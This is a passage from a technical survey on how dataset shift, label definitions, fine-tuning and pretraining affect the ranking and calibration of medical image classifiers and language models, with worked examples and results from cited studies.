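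A new definition of the condition can harm both ranking and calibration even if the patients and the model stay the same. Suppose 20 of 100 films show a pneumothorax, and a model gives those films a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0. Its ranking and calibration are perfect. If hospital B counts only the ten pneumothoraces large enough to need treatment, half the films with a score of 1 become negative and AUROC falls to 0.94. A stricter definition could also raise AUROC, for instance if the model had given large pneumothoraces much higher scores than small ones.

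In *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on gene activity in tumours from METABRIC, a breast cancer collection with six subtypes. They tested it on two collections that follow the PAM50 standard, which has five subtypes and does not include "claudin-low". Any tumour that the classifier labelled claudin-low therefore counted as an error.

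In the larger PAM50 collection, the model classified 75 of the 987 tumours as claudin-low, which was not one of the collection's labels. Its accuracy was 73.8%, the same as on METABRIC test patients, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the METABRIC task included claudin-low. When Liu and colleagues removed claudin-low from the possible answers and rescaled the other probabilities, accuracy rose to 79.7%. In the smaller collection, of 266 tumours, it rose from 63.2% to 68.4%. They did not retrain the model, so these gains came from restricting its answers to the labels used in the target collections.

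Liu and colleagues corrected separately for the different frequencies of the subtypes, using the multiclass prior-odds formula, which multiplies the probability of class $k$ by $\pi_{t,k}/\pi_{s,k}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. In the larger collection, removing claudin-low had already improved the Brier score (summed over the classes) from 0.376 to 0.291. The frequency correction improved it further, to 0.275, and raised accuracy to 80.7%, but it favoured the common subtypes, and the average F1 score across subtypes fell from 0.757 to 0.737.

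Correcting the frequencies did not remove the need to read the labelling rules. When Liu and colleagues ran the correction without first removing claudin-low, it estimated that 7.5% of the tumours belonged to that subtype, although the true figure under PAM50 was zero. Two other methods for detecting the missing class from unlabelled data also failed. A hospital should therefore check how the target defines its labels before interpreting a change in performance as a change in the model's skill.

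### Predicting from causes and from effects

Hospital B will rarely know in advance which shift it faces. In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, Van Amsterdam (2024) argues that one can predict the shift from the direction of cause and effect.

Van Amsterdam starts from the fact that discrimination depends on the distribution of the inputs given the outcome, while calibration depends on the distribution of the outcome given the inputs. A change in case mix is then defined as a change in how common the causes are, but not in how they produce their effects. For example, a specialist hospital may see more people with diabetes than a general practitioner does, but diabetes raises the risk of a heart attack equally in both places.

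Prognosis usually means predicting an effect from its causes, as when a doctor estimates the risk of a future heart attack from age and cholesterol. A change in case mix then alters $P(X)$ but not $P(Y\mid X)$, which is covariate shift. Diagnosis usually means inferring a cause from its effects, as when a doctor infers a heart attack from chest pain and an abnormal electrocardiogram. A change in case mix then alters $P(Y)$ but not $P(X\mid Y)$, which is label shift. When case mix changes, prognostic models should therefore keep their calibration, while diagnostic models should keep their discrimination.

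Van Amsterdam's proofs do not establish the paper's further conclusion that a change in case mix never preserves both ranking quality and calibration. Label shift does make a calibrated model miscalibrated, except at scores of 0 and 1, but covariate shift need not change AUROC. If hospital B has older patients but fewer smokers than hospital A, risk could have the same distribution at both hospitals, and a model that predicted every patient's risk correctly would keep both its AUROC and its calibration.

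For images, the causal direction between image and label depends on where the labels come from. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether digitally editing the image before it was labelled could have changed the label. Editing a photograph of a mole would not change a biopsy result, so a model that predicts the biopsy result is inferring a cause from its effect. The same edit could change a dermatologist's visual verdict of "suspicious", so the image is a cause of that label. The direction is harder to determine for labels from radiology reports, such as those in the NIH collection, because the radiologist may also have relied on blood tests.

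### Testing the causal account

Van Amsterdam simulated diagnosis and prognosis in screening, general practice and hospital settings. For diagnosis, the disease had a prevalence of 20%, 33% or 50%, and a test result averaged one standard deviation higher in ill people than in healthy ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.76 at any prevalence. For prognosis, patients' true risks came from a different distribution in each setting. Van Amsterdam trained a model of each kind in every setting and tested it in all three. Across settings, AUROC changed only for the prognostic models and calibration only for the diagnostic ones. The simulation illustrates the theory but doesn't test it, because it assumes the theory's definition of case mix.

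For a test on real models, van Amsterdam used a published review of cardiovascular prediction models. It contained 1,170 external validations of 342 models with the necessary AUROCs. Van Amsterdam measured how much of each model's advantage over chance it gained or lost:

$$\delta = \frac{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{new}}-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{original}}}{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{original}}-0.5}.$$

The variance of $\delta$ was 8.2 times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). For models with an original AUROC of 0.80, this corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.12 for prognostic models and 0.04 for diagnostic ones.

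The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but the evidence is limited. Only 11 of the 342 models were diagnostic, and they accounted for 16 validations. Many of the other validations tested the same models, so they were not independent. The review also had no numerical calibration results, so van Amsterdam could not test whether prognostic models keep their calibration.

### Confounded and mixed predictors

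Some predictors are neither causes nor effects of the outcome. Van Amsterdam's example is yellow fingers, which help predict lung cancer because smoking causes both. Suppose that 60% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have yellow fingers, and that 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers develop lung cancer, whatever the colour of their fingers. If the share of smokers falls from 50% to 20%, the cancer risk falls from 9.3% to 7.8% for people with yellow fingers and from 3.7% to 1.9% for everyone else. AUROC rises from 0.62 to 0.65. Adding smoking to the model would restore calibration, because the risks for smokers and non-smokers have not changed.

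*Directed acyclic graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling* suggests that a diagnostic model could transfer better if the disease and the predictor share a cause.

In *Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment*, Fehr, Piccininni and colleagues (2023) compared causes, effects and a mixture of the two as predictors of cognitive impairment. They drew a causal graph linking 16 predictors to cognitive impairment and fitted it to data from 1,737 participants in an Alzheimer's study. They then used the graph to generate artificial populations, including one in which they reduced the mean age from 73 to 35.

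Calibration was measured with the integrated calibration index (ICI), the average absolute gap between predicted and observed risk along a fitted curve. For logistic regression, this error rose by 0.009 when the predictors were only direct causes of impairment, by 0.031 with all 16 predictors, and by 0.300 with only direct effects, such as brain volumes and cognitive test scores. Calibration was thus stable with causes alone and worsened only a little with all the predictors.

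Age was a confounder that affected other variables in the graph as well as impairment, so this wasn't simple label shift. The prevalence of impairment fell only from 70.0% to 68.3%, so the prior-odds formula would have changed the scores very little. AUROC barely changed for any of the models, although the theory suggests it should change for those that use causes. The age shift was also extreme, since the original study had enrolled only people aged 55 to 90. When the mean age was 65, calibration was nearly unchanged for both the causes-only model and the mixed model.

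### When calibration is already imperfect at the source

Van Amsterdam's theorem about calibration assumes the model has no error for any kind of patient at the source. Suppose instead that a model's predicted risk is off by 0.01 for people under 60 and by 0.15 for everyone else. Its average error is 0.024 where 10% of patients are 60 or older, but 0.094 where 60% are, even though the model and the risk for each kind of patient are the same in both places.

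Fehr and colleagues saw this problem with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Forests that used only causes as predictors had a calibration error of 0.035 in the source population, compared with 0.009 for logistic regression. Their calibration also changed considerably in the new populations, even though causes were supposed to be stable predictors. Fehr and colleagues warn that a model based on effects may be better calibrated in a new population than one based on causes if it was better calibrated in the source population.

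Real prognostic models can lose far more calibration than the theory suggests. Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, used data from six hospitals to predict whether colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver would return within five years of surgery. Their models trained on surgery-only patients at Johns Hopkins had a calibration error below 0.10 in Rotterdam and Yokohama, but nearly 0.35 in Graz. Five-year survival without recurrence was between 22% and 25% at Johns Hopkins, Rotterdam and Yokohama, and 62% in Graz.

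The models used inputs such as the number and size of the tumours. If the hospitals had differed only in the distribution of these inputs, a model that gave every patient the correct probability would have stayed calibrated. Bertsimas and colleagues suggest that standards of care and unmeasured factors, such as genetic changes in the tumours, can also differ between hospitals, which would produce conditional shift. But the Johns Hopkins models were probably imperfect anyway, because they were trained on only 157 patients. The study's measure of distance between hospitals combines differences in inputs and outcomes, so it cannot separate these explanations.

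Calibration can also drift over time within one region. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* describes a model that predicts deaths in Silesian intensive care units. In later years the model kept its discrimination and a calibration slope near 1, but its intercept shifted, and it predicted too many deaths among some patients. Van Amsterdam's theory predicts this pattern for diagnostic models, but this model was prognostic. A hospital that adopts a prognostic model should therefore check its calibration, even if all the predictors are plausible causes.

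### Why a bound on error does not bound calibration

Learning theory offers a guarantee that doesn't require a particular kind of shift, but it concerns the error rate. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider classifiers $h$ that answer only yes or no and come from a fixed class $\mathcal{H}$. Let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ be a classifier's error rates in the source and the target. Apart from a term for sampling error, their bound is

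$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S,D_T) + \lambda.$$

The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ measures how differently the inputs are distributed in the two domains. Any two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree on some fraction of the inputs in each domain, and the divergence is twice the largest difference between the source and target fractions across all pairs. Hospital B can estimate it from unlabelled films. The last term, $\lambda$, is the sum of the source and target errors of $h^*$, the classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ for which that sum is smallest.

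The bound follows from combining three inequalities. The target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree in the target. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate in the source by at most half the divergence. In the source, they can disagree only when one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most $\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)$.

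A large conditional shift can make $\lambda$ large, because there may be no single classifier that works well in both domains. Feng and Tian (2024) point out in their course slides, *Lecture 2*, that estimating $\lambda$ requires labelled data. Hospital B therefore cannot calculate the full bound from unlabelled films, however similar they look to hospital A's.

A model with zero target error can still give poor probabilities. Suppose it gives 0.51 to every ill patient and 0.49 to every healthy one. With a threshold of 0.5 it makes no mistakes, but its calibration error is 0.49. A model with a low error rate can also rank patients badly. If 5% of patients are ill, a model that scores everyone below 0.5 has an error rate of 5%, even if it ranks every ill patient below every healthy one.

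Feng and Tian extend the argument to other bounded losses that satisfy the triangle inequality. One is the absolute difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. Its average is never smaller than the calibration error, so an upper bound on this average would also limit miscalibration, but often too loosely to be useful. If every patient has a risk of 0.3, a model that correctly gives them all 0.3 has an average absolute error of $2\times0.3\times0.7=0.42$. Any valid bound on that error must be at least 0.42, although the model's calibration error is zero.

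## What pretraining and fine-tuning do to a model's scores

Fine-tuning would change a classifier's scores even if hospital B's patients matched hospital A's exactly. It adjusts the weights to lower a loss on B's labelled films, which can change both the size and the order of the scores. Any damage depends on how many films B has, which weights can change and when training stops.

### Why confidence keeps rising

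For one film with label $y$, logit $z$ and probability $p$, the slope of the log loss, or cross-entropy, is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z} = p - y.$$

For a positive film, the slope is negative whenever $p$ is below 1, so a training step on that film raises its logit even if its score is already 0.99. For a negative film, the step lowers the logit. The steps shrink as the scores approach 0 and 1, but they never reach zero. Once a linear head classifies every training film correctly, doubling its weights doubles every logit and lowers the loss further.

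A small training set is easy to classify perfectly. A probe on 1,024 features can almost always separate 12 films without a mistake, even if their labels are random. Once the probe separates them, training can lower the loss just by making the logits larger.

New films show the cost. Suppose the model classifies 80% of them correctly, and every logit is either $m$ or $-m$. The loss on the training films, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, falls towards zero as $m$ grows. The expected loss on new films is

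$$0.8\log(1+e^{-m}) + 0.2\log(1+e^{m}),$$

which is lowest at $m=\log 4\approx1.39$, where the model's confidence is 0.80. At $m=4$ its confidence is 0.98 and the loss has risen from 0.50 to 0.82. The model still makes the same predictions and its AUROC is the same, because only the scale of the logits has changed. Temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one fitted number $T$, would repair this example with $T=2.9$.

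*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang et al., 2026) tracked calibration during the training of two image classifiers and the fine-tuning of Llama3-8B, a language model, on school science questions. In all three models, expected calibration error on validation data reached its minimum early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. One of the image classifiers, a ResNet-50, was best calibrated at epoch 60 of 200. Its predictions for some images had low confidence at that point, but by the end of training they were nearly as confident as the rest.

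Stopping training early and penalizing large weights both limit the size of the logits. A strong enough penalty makes the model underconfident, so that it is right more often than its probabilities imply.

### How a new head distorts old features

Larger logits alone leave the order of cases intact. Changes to the features can alter the order, and Kumar and colleagues worked out how this happens in a simplified network. Its extractor multiplies the input by a matrix $B$, so that $f(x)=v^\top Bx$, and it trains on squared error. For one training example, the gradient for the extractor is

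$$\nabla_B\,\ell = 2\,(v^\top Bx - y)\,v\,x^\top.$$

The final factor $x^\top$ confines the update to directions that appear in the training data. If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to every training input, then $x^\top u=0$ and the feature $Bu$ never changes. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features of inputs like those in the training set and leaves the others unchanged. However, all inputs share the same head, which adjusts to the features that changed.

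A two-dimensional example shows the result. Suppose the true output is $x_1+x_2$ and pretraining has found the right extractor, $B=(1,1)$. The only training input is $(1,0)$, with output 1. The table gives the outcome of training in very small steps.

| Method | Final extractor | Final head | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning, head starts at 0 | (1.27, 1) | 0.79 | 1 | 0.79 |
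| Fine-tuning, head starts at 2 | (0.55, 1) | 1.82 | 1 | 1.82 |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The correct output is 1 in both cases. All four methods fit the training input perfectly, but fine-tuning from a poor head gives the wrong answer in the direction absent from the fine-tuning data. This error can also reverse the ranking. The input $(0,1.1)$ should score higher than $(1,0)$, but after fine-tuning from a head of 0, it scores 0.86 and $(1,0)$ scores 1. No increasing function of the scores can restore the correct order.

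The last row of the table shows the remedy that Kumar and colleagues recommend. They train a linear probe on the frozen features, then start full fine-tuning with its head. Because this head already fits the training data fairly well, the errors $v^\top Bx-y$ are small and so are the updates to the extractor. In the example they are exactly zero. The much lower learning rate that Li and colleagues used for their extractor also limits how far the features move while the head is still poor.

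Kumar and colleagues compared full fine-tuning, linear probing, and probing followed by fine-tuning on ten pairs of image collections, training on one collection in each pair and testing on both. Full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy on the collection it trained on and 59% on the other. Linear probing averaged 83% and 66%. Probing first and then fine-tuning was about one percentage point more accurate than full fine-tuning on the first collection and ten points more accurate on the second, and it changed the features 10 to 100 times less. When the pretrained features were good and the shift was large, full fine-tuning was less accurate than linear probing on the shifted data at every stage of training, so stopping early did not help it catch up.

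If the pretrained features were weaker, or the two collections very similar, full fine-tuning could beat the probe on the second collection too. The experiments measured accuracy, not AUROC or calibration. The theory implies a risk for hospital B on films unlike those the hospital used for fine-tuning, such as films from a scanner that arrives a year later, and a test set from the old scanner would not reveal that risk.

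### Classes missing from the fine-tuning data

Sometimes hospital B has labels for only some of the classes that a model can recognise. A pathology model might distinguish nine kinds of tissue, for example, but B's labelled slides might show only five. Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues studied this situation in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (2024), using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet photographs. They fine-tuned it on drawings, paintings and sketches from half the classes, then tested it on such images from all of them.

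With a softmax output, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit of class $k$ is $p_k-\mathbf{1}(y=k)$. For a class that never appears as a label during fine-tuning, this is $p_k$, which is always positive, so every training step pushes that class's logit down. Suppose an image belongs to an absent class with a logit of 3, another absent class has a logit of 1, and the best of the fine-tuning classes has a logit of 2. The correct class gets a probability of 0.67. If fine-tuning lowers both absent logits by 4, that probability drops to 0.05 and the model assigns the image to the wrong class, even though the two absent classes are still in the right order.

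Mai and colleagues separated these effects by splitting the probability of an absent class $c$ into two factors:

$$P(c\mid x) = P(\text{absent}\mid x)\times P(c\mid \text{absent},x).$$

The first factor collapsed during fine-tuning. The second, the network's accuracy when it had to choose only among absent classes, rose in the first few epochs and then stayed stable. The features also improved. Mai and colleagues tested them with a classifier that ignores the network's head and assigns each image to the class with the nearest average features. Its accuracy on absent classes rose from 32.5% to 50.5%.

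The damage was mostly a difference in scale between the logits of the fine-tuning classes and those of the absent classes, so adding one constant to all the absent classes' logits repaired much of it. Mai and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the constant without images from the absent classes. In the first, they used the average gap between the two sets of logits on the fine-tuning data. In the second, they treated some of the fine-tuning classes as absent and looked for the constant that balanced accuracy between those classes and the rest.

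| Model | Accuracy, fine-tuning classes | Accuracy, absent classes |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.5% | 23.8% |
| After fine-tuning | 81.3% | 3.5% |
| With constant from average gap | 80.3% | 30.5% |
| With constant from pretend-absent classes | 60.1% | 54.0% |

The "calibration" in the paper's title refers to this balancing of logits. Mai and colleagues did not test whether the corrected probabilities matched observed frequencies, and a constant that balances accuracy need not make them match. The problem is also specific to softmax outputs, where the class probabilities must sum to one. It does not apply to a chest X-ray network with a separate sigmoid for each finding, because those probabilities have no fixed sum.

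These results seem to conflict with those of Kumar and colleagues, since fine-tuning improved the features of classes it had never seen. The same equation accounts for both. In a linear extractor, one training step with learning rate $\eta$ on $N$ images changes the features $h$ of some other image $x$ to

$$h - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (x_i^\top x)\,\nabla_{h_i}\ell,$$

where $h_i$ are the features of training image $x_i$. If $x$ is perpendicular to the training images, its features stay put, as Kumar and colleagues describe. If it resembles them, its features move with theirs. Mai and colleagues tested on the same styles of picture that they used for fine-tuning, so a sketch of an absent class could benefit from what the network learned about sketches in general. The benefit was smaller when the fine-tuning classes were all dogs or all animals and the absent classes included televisions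 and trucks. It also depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Plain stochastic gradient descent was reliable, whereas adaptive methods such as Adam needed small learning rates.

### The dispute over pretraining

Fine-tuning can worsen a model's scores in several ways, but a hospital that avoids it by training from scratch may do worse. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) compared image classifiers trained from scratch with others pretrained on small versions of ImageNet photographs. Pretraining reduced the root mean square gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.133 to 0.036 on CIFAR-100, from 0.064 to 0.029 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.085 to 0.042 on Tiny ImageNet.

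The comparison varied the training schedule as well as the starting weights. The networks trained from scratch ran for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1, while the pretrained ones were fine-tuned for 10 or 20 epochs at 0.001. Since confidence tends to grow with training, some of the calibration gain may have come from the shorter run and lower learning rate on the target data. This may not matter to a hospital choosing between the two procedures, but it weakens the evidence that pretrained features are themselves better calibrated.

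Mohta and Raffel (2021) found in *The Impact of Domain Shift on the Calibration of Fine-Tuned Models* that the benefit shrinks when the pretraining and fine-tuning tasks come from different domains. Hendrycks and colleagues had seen little sign of this when they replaced ImageNet with a collection of scenes, which raised the error on CIFAR-10 from 0.029 to 0.031. But both collections consist of ordinary photographs, as CIFAR-10 does, so this was a mild test. The domain shift is much larger when a hospital starts from ImageNet weights and fine-tunes on medical images.

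Fine-tuning can undo the good calibration that a language model gets from pretraining. He, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, studied RoBERTa, which learns by filling in hidden words. With the usual 15% of words hidden, its ECE on that task ranged from 0.027 to 0.075 across seven text collections. They then fine-tuned it to recognise pairs of questions with the same meaning. ECE was 0.024 on new question pairs but 0.101 on pairs of Twitter messages, where accuracy fell from 91% to 86%. After three epochs of fine-tuning, the model's average confidence was close to 100% even on Wikipedia passages, for which the task made no sense.

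He et al. got the best result on the Twitter pairs by continuing the model's pretraining task during fine-tuning. While training on the question pairs, the model also had to fill in hidden words in text from its pretraining data and match the original model's predictions for them. This lowered ECE on the Twitter pairs from 0.101 to 0.013 with no loss of accuracy there, though accuracy on the question pairs fell by just under one point. Freezing the original weights and training a small number of added ones reduced ECE much less. With LoRA, a common method of this kind, ECE on the Twitter pairs was still 0.086, and on a commonsense reasoning task LoRA raised in-domain ECE from 0.014 to 0.051. Continuing the pretraining task requires access to the pretraining data, which a hospital that downloads a model may not have.

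Later work mostly supports the benefit of pretraining and suggests that its scale and quality matter. In *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection*, Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 100 pretrained image models and tested them on domains left out of fine-tuning. Larger models and larger pretraining datasets generally improved both accuracy and calibration, though VGG and MLP-Mixer networks were exceptions. Because all 100 models were pretrained, the study does not compare pretraining with training from scratch. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Where Are We with Calibration Under Dataset Shift in Image Classification?* and found that classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models did consistently better than randomly initialised ones.

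*Fine-Tuning with Uncertainty-Aware Priors Makes Vision and Language Foundation Models More Reliable* starts from the observation that fine-tuned models predict better than models trained from scratch but can still be poorly calibrated and fail to flag unfamiliar inputs. Naganuma and colleagues advise comparing ECE mainly between accurate models, because a model that has learned nothing can have a low ECE.

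### When more source labels make calibration worse

Linear probes leave the pretrained features unchanged, so they avoid feature distortion, but their calibration can still fail after transfer. In *PRISM*, Koyun (2026) trained probes on eight foundation models, seven pretrained on pathology images and one, CLIP, on general images and captions. The probes were trained on six collections of small image tiles cut from microscope slides, using 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the available labels. The training sets ranged from 7 to 262,144 tiles.

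Koyun tested transfer in two ways. The first test used Camelyon17, a collection of lymph node tissue from five hospitals, all labelled as tumour or normal. Training at one hospital and testing at another gives 20 pairs. Half the tiles at every hospital showed tumour, so prevalence did not differ between hospitals. The second test used four pairs of collections that differed in tissue, site and the meaning of a positive label. In one pair, Koyun trained a probe to distinguish two kinds of bowel polyp, then tested it on detecting tumour in lymph nodes.

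When models were transferred between hospitals, more source labels usually improved calibration in the target. Going from 1% to 100% of the labels lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.149 on average and raised it in only 10 of the 160 combinations of model and hospital pair. When the label definitions changed, ECE rose in 28 of 32 combinations, by 0.082 on average. The ECE of a probe on UNI, a large pathology model, rose from 0.225 to 0.439 when it moved from polyps to lymph nodes. A probe on another model, GigaPath, ended with an ECE of 0.462 and an AUROC of 0.487, which is no better than guessing.

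Koyun then pooled all 192 combinations and grouped them by how well the probe ranked target tiles.

| AUROC in the target | Combinations | ECE rose with more source labels | Average change in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.55 | 16 | 88% | +0.081 |
| 0.55 to 0.70 | 17 | 88% | +0.089 |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 7 | 86% | +0.110 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 13 | 8% | −0.074 |
| 0.95 or above | 139 | 1% | −0.172 |

The growth of the logits offers a likely explanation. Koyun's probes minimise

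$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \ell_i,$$

where $w$ holds the probe's weights, $\ell_i$ is the log loss on tile $i$, and $C$ stays at 1. With few tiles the penalty on large weights dominates and the scores stay close together. Each extra tile adds to the second term, so the weights can grow and the scores spread out.

Training that makes scores more extreme can improve or worsen calibration, depending on how well the model ranks. Suppose half the target tiles are positive, and a probe gives half of all the tiles a score of 0.6 and the rest 0.4. More training changes these scores to 0.95 and 0.05. If the probe ranks well, so that 95% of the high-scoring group and 5% of the low-scoring group are positive, its expected calibration error (ECE) falls from 0.35 to zero. If it ranks at random, half of each group is positive and its ECE rises from 0.10 to 0.45.

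Temperature scaling fitted on source data can worsen calibration on the target for the same reason. In 252 of 288 combinations of model, collection and label fraction, the fitted temperature was below 1, so the probe was underconfident and scaling enlarged its logits. For one probe trained on 1% of the labels, this cut ECE on the source from 0.465 to 0.020. But when Koyun applied source-fitted temperatures to the target, ECE worsened in 61% of cases on the four pairs with changed labels, compared with 16% between hospitals.

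Koyun describes the link between ranking and calibration as an association, not a causal finding, and doesn't offer 0.85 as a general threshold. All eight Camelyon17 hospital pairs below 0.85 come from CLIP. Some failing probes gave nearly every tile the same class, but the association remained among the 163 combinations where this never happened.

The choice of $C$ is another limitation. Koyun repeated the tests on the four changed-label pairs with values from 0.01 to 100. At every value, ECE rose with more source labels in 20 to 28 of the 32 combinations, but the size of the increase depended on $C$. For the transfer from polyps to lymph nodes, four large models trained on all the labels had an ECE of 0.22 to 0.25 at the smallest value and 0.44 to 0.50 at the largest. Koyun takes this as support for the idea that less constrained probes specialise too much in the source, which is consistent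 with the growth of the logits.

Within the source collections, changing the probe setting $C$ barely altered which foundation models ranked best by AUROC, but it almost completely reshuffled their order by ECE. On three collections, with $C=1$ and 1% of the labels, CLIP had the lowest AUROC but the best calibration after temperature scaling. On one of them, it assigned 92% of the test tiles to a single class. A hospital should therefore compare the calibration of complete classifiers, using the probe settings it plans to use, instead of looking for the best-calibrated foundation model.

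### When adaptation makes a model worse

Negative transfer occurs when transfer leaves a model worse on the target than it would have been otherwise. Under Wu and He's definition of transfer learning, the natural comparison is with a model trained only on target data. *MedAdaptAgent* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead used the source model without any adaptation as the baseline. This is often the practical comparison for hospital B, which already has A's model and must decide whether to change it. A fine-tuned model can be worse than A's original but better than a network that B trained from scratch on a dozen films.

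Gu and colleagues tested 13 transfers between collections of eye photographs, skin images, chest X-rays and tissue slides. Each transfer had 12 labelled target images, except one with nine classes, which had 18. They compared fixed recipes with MedAdaptAgent, in which a language model proposes adaptation experiments and a separate rule determines whether the result should replace the original model.

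| Adaptation | Mean AUROC in the target | Transfers made worse | Largest fall in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.810 | – | – |
| Head only | 0.846 | 6 of 13 | 0.067 |
| All weights | 0.712 | 10 of 13 | 0.510 |
| MedAdaptAgent | 0.837 | 3 of 13 | 0.107 |

A fall of 0.510 would take even a perfect model below chance. Tuning only the head gave the best average but still harmed nearly half the transfers, so an average gain does not reliably predict the result at one hospital. At one Camelyon17 hospital, head tuning raised one network's AUROC from 0.703 to 0.911, while MedAdaptAgent left another network unchanged at 0.931.

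Full fine-tuning might have done better with a lower learning rate. Gu and colleagues used $10^{-3}$ for every weight, ten thousand times the rate Li and colleagues used for their extractor. A small number of labelled images also doesn't always rule out deeper changes. In a separate test on outlining organs and tumours, Gu and colleagues tuned the later layers of a network. This harmed seven of ten transfers with one labelled image, but only one of ten with five images. An outline labels every pixel, so five outlined images carry far more information than five diagnoses.

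Twelve labels are also too few to detect harm reliably. In one draw of labelled films for a transfer from NIH to CheXpert, an adapted model looked better than the original on the small sample, but its AUROC on the test films was 0.617, compared with 0.788 for the original. MedAdaptAgent's rule reduces such mistakes by requiring evidence of improvement over the original. Over four draws of labels, the rule led to 9 harmful replacements in 52 decisions, compared with 13 when choosing the model with the highest AUROC on the labelled sample.

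That rule uses the probability assigned to the correct class, which can improve while ranking gets worse. Suppose a model assigns a 0.6 probability of being positive to each of two positive films and 0.5 to each of two negative ones. Its AUROC is 1, and the average probability assigned to the correct class is 0.55. An adapted model assigns 0.95 and 0.40 to the positive films and 0.45 and 0.10 to the negative ones. The average rises to 0.70, but the AUROC drops to 0.75. Gu and colleagues reported only AUROC for their final classification results, so their study doesn't show how often adaptation harmed calibration.

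### Anchoring a model to its earlier uncertainty

If a model becomes overconfident late in training, one remedy is to keep its predictions close to those of an earlier copy. Xie and colleagues do this with a method called EUA-Cal. They train a model normally, select the epoch with the lowest calibration error on validation data, and freeze a copy from that epoch. Further training fits the model to the labels while keeping it close to two sets of probabilities from the frozen copy. The first set is the copy's ordinary predictions, and the second depends on how near each case lies to the typical features of each class.

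The loss adds two penalties to cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^{\mathrm{early}}\,\Vert\, p) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q^{\mathrm{early}}\,\Vert\, p).$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the current probabilities $p$ are from the early ones, and Xie and colleagues recommend weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between 0.1 and 0.3. For a single training case with label vector $y$, the loss is lowest at

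$$p = \frac{y+\alpha\,p^{\mathrm{early}}+\beta\,q^{\mathrm{early}}}{1+\alpha+\beta}.$$

Training therefore no longer pushes the logits to grow without limit, and the penalty limits confidence most where the early model was unsure. With both weights at 0.2, the target for the correct class is 0.91 instead of 1 if its probability was 0.70 in both early sets, and 0.997 if it was 0.99 in both.

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. Ordinary fine-tuning gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.172 and an accuracy of 81.3%. EUA-Cal, which used an early copy of the model as an anchor, reduced ECE to 0.036, with an accuracy of 80.9%. With a late copy as the anchor, ECE was 0.097, so much of the benefit came from choosing an early one.

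When the model was fine-tuned on an easier set of science questions and tested on ARC-Challenge, EUA-Cal cut calibration error from 0.183 to 0.093, but accuracy fell from 79.8% to 77.6%. Even with EUA-Cal, calibration error was about two and a half times as high as when the model had trained on ARC-Challenge questions.

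## Language models after instruction and preference training

Chat models are built by transfer learning. A developer first trains a base model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text, then trains it further to answer users, a phase known as post-training. Post-training often changes the objective as well as the data, so it can damage calibration in a way that ordinary fine-tuning does not.

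Instruction and preference training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from example requests and answers, using the same log loss as pretraining. Preference training comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from their choices to score answers, and the language model learns to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. "Instruction tuning" can mean the supervised stage alone or the whole process.

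### Why the objective matters

A scoring rule gives a forecast a penalty once the outcome is known, and it is proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true probability. Log loss, like the Brier score, meets this condition strictly. If an answer is right with probability $q$ and the model gives it probability $p$, the expected loss and its slope are

$$L(p) = -q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p), \qquad L'(p)=\frac{p-q}{p(1-p)},$$

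so the loss is lowest at $p=q$.

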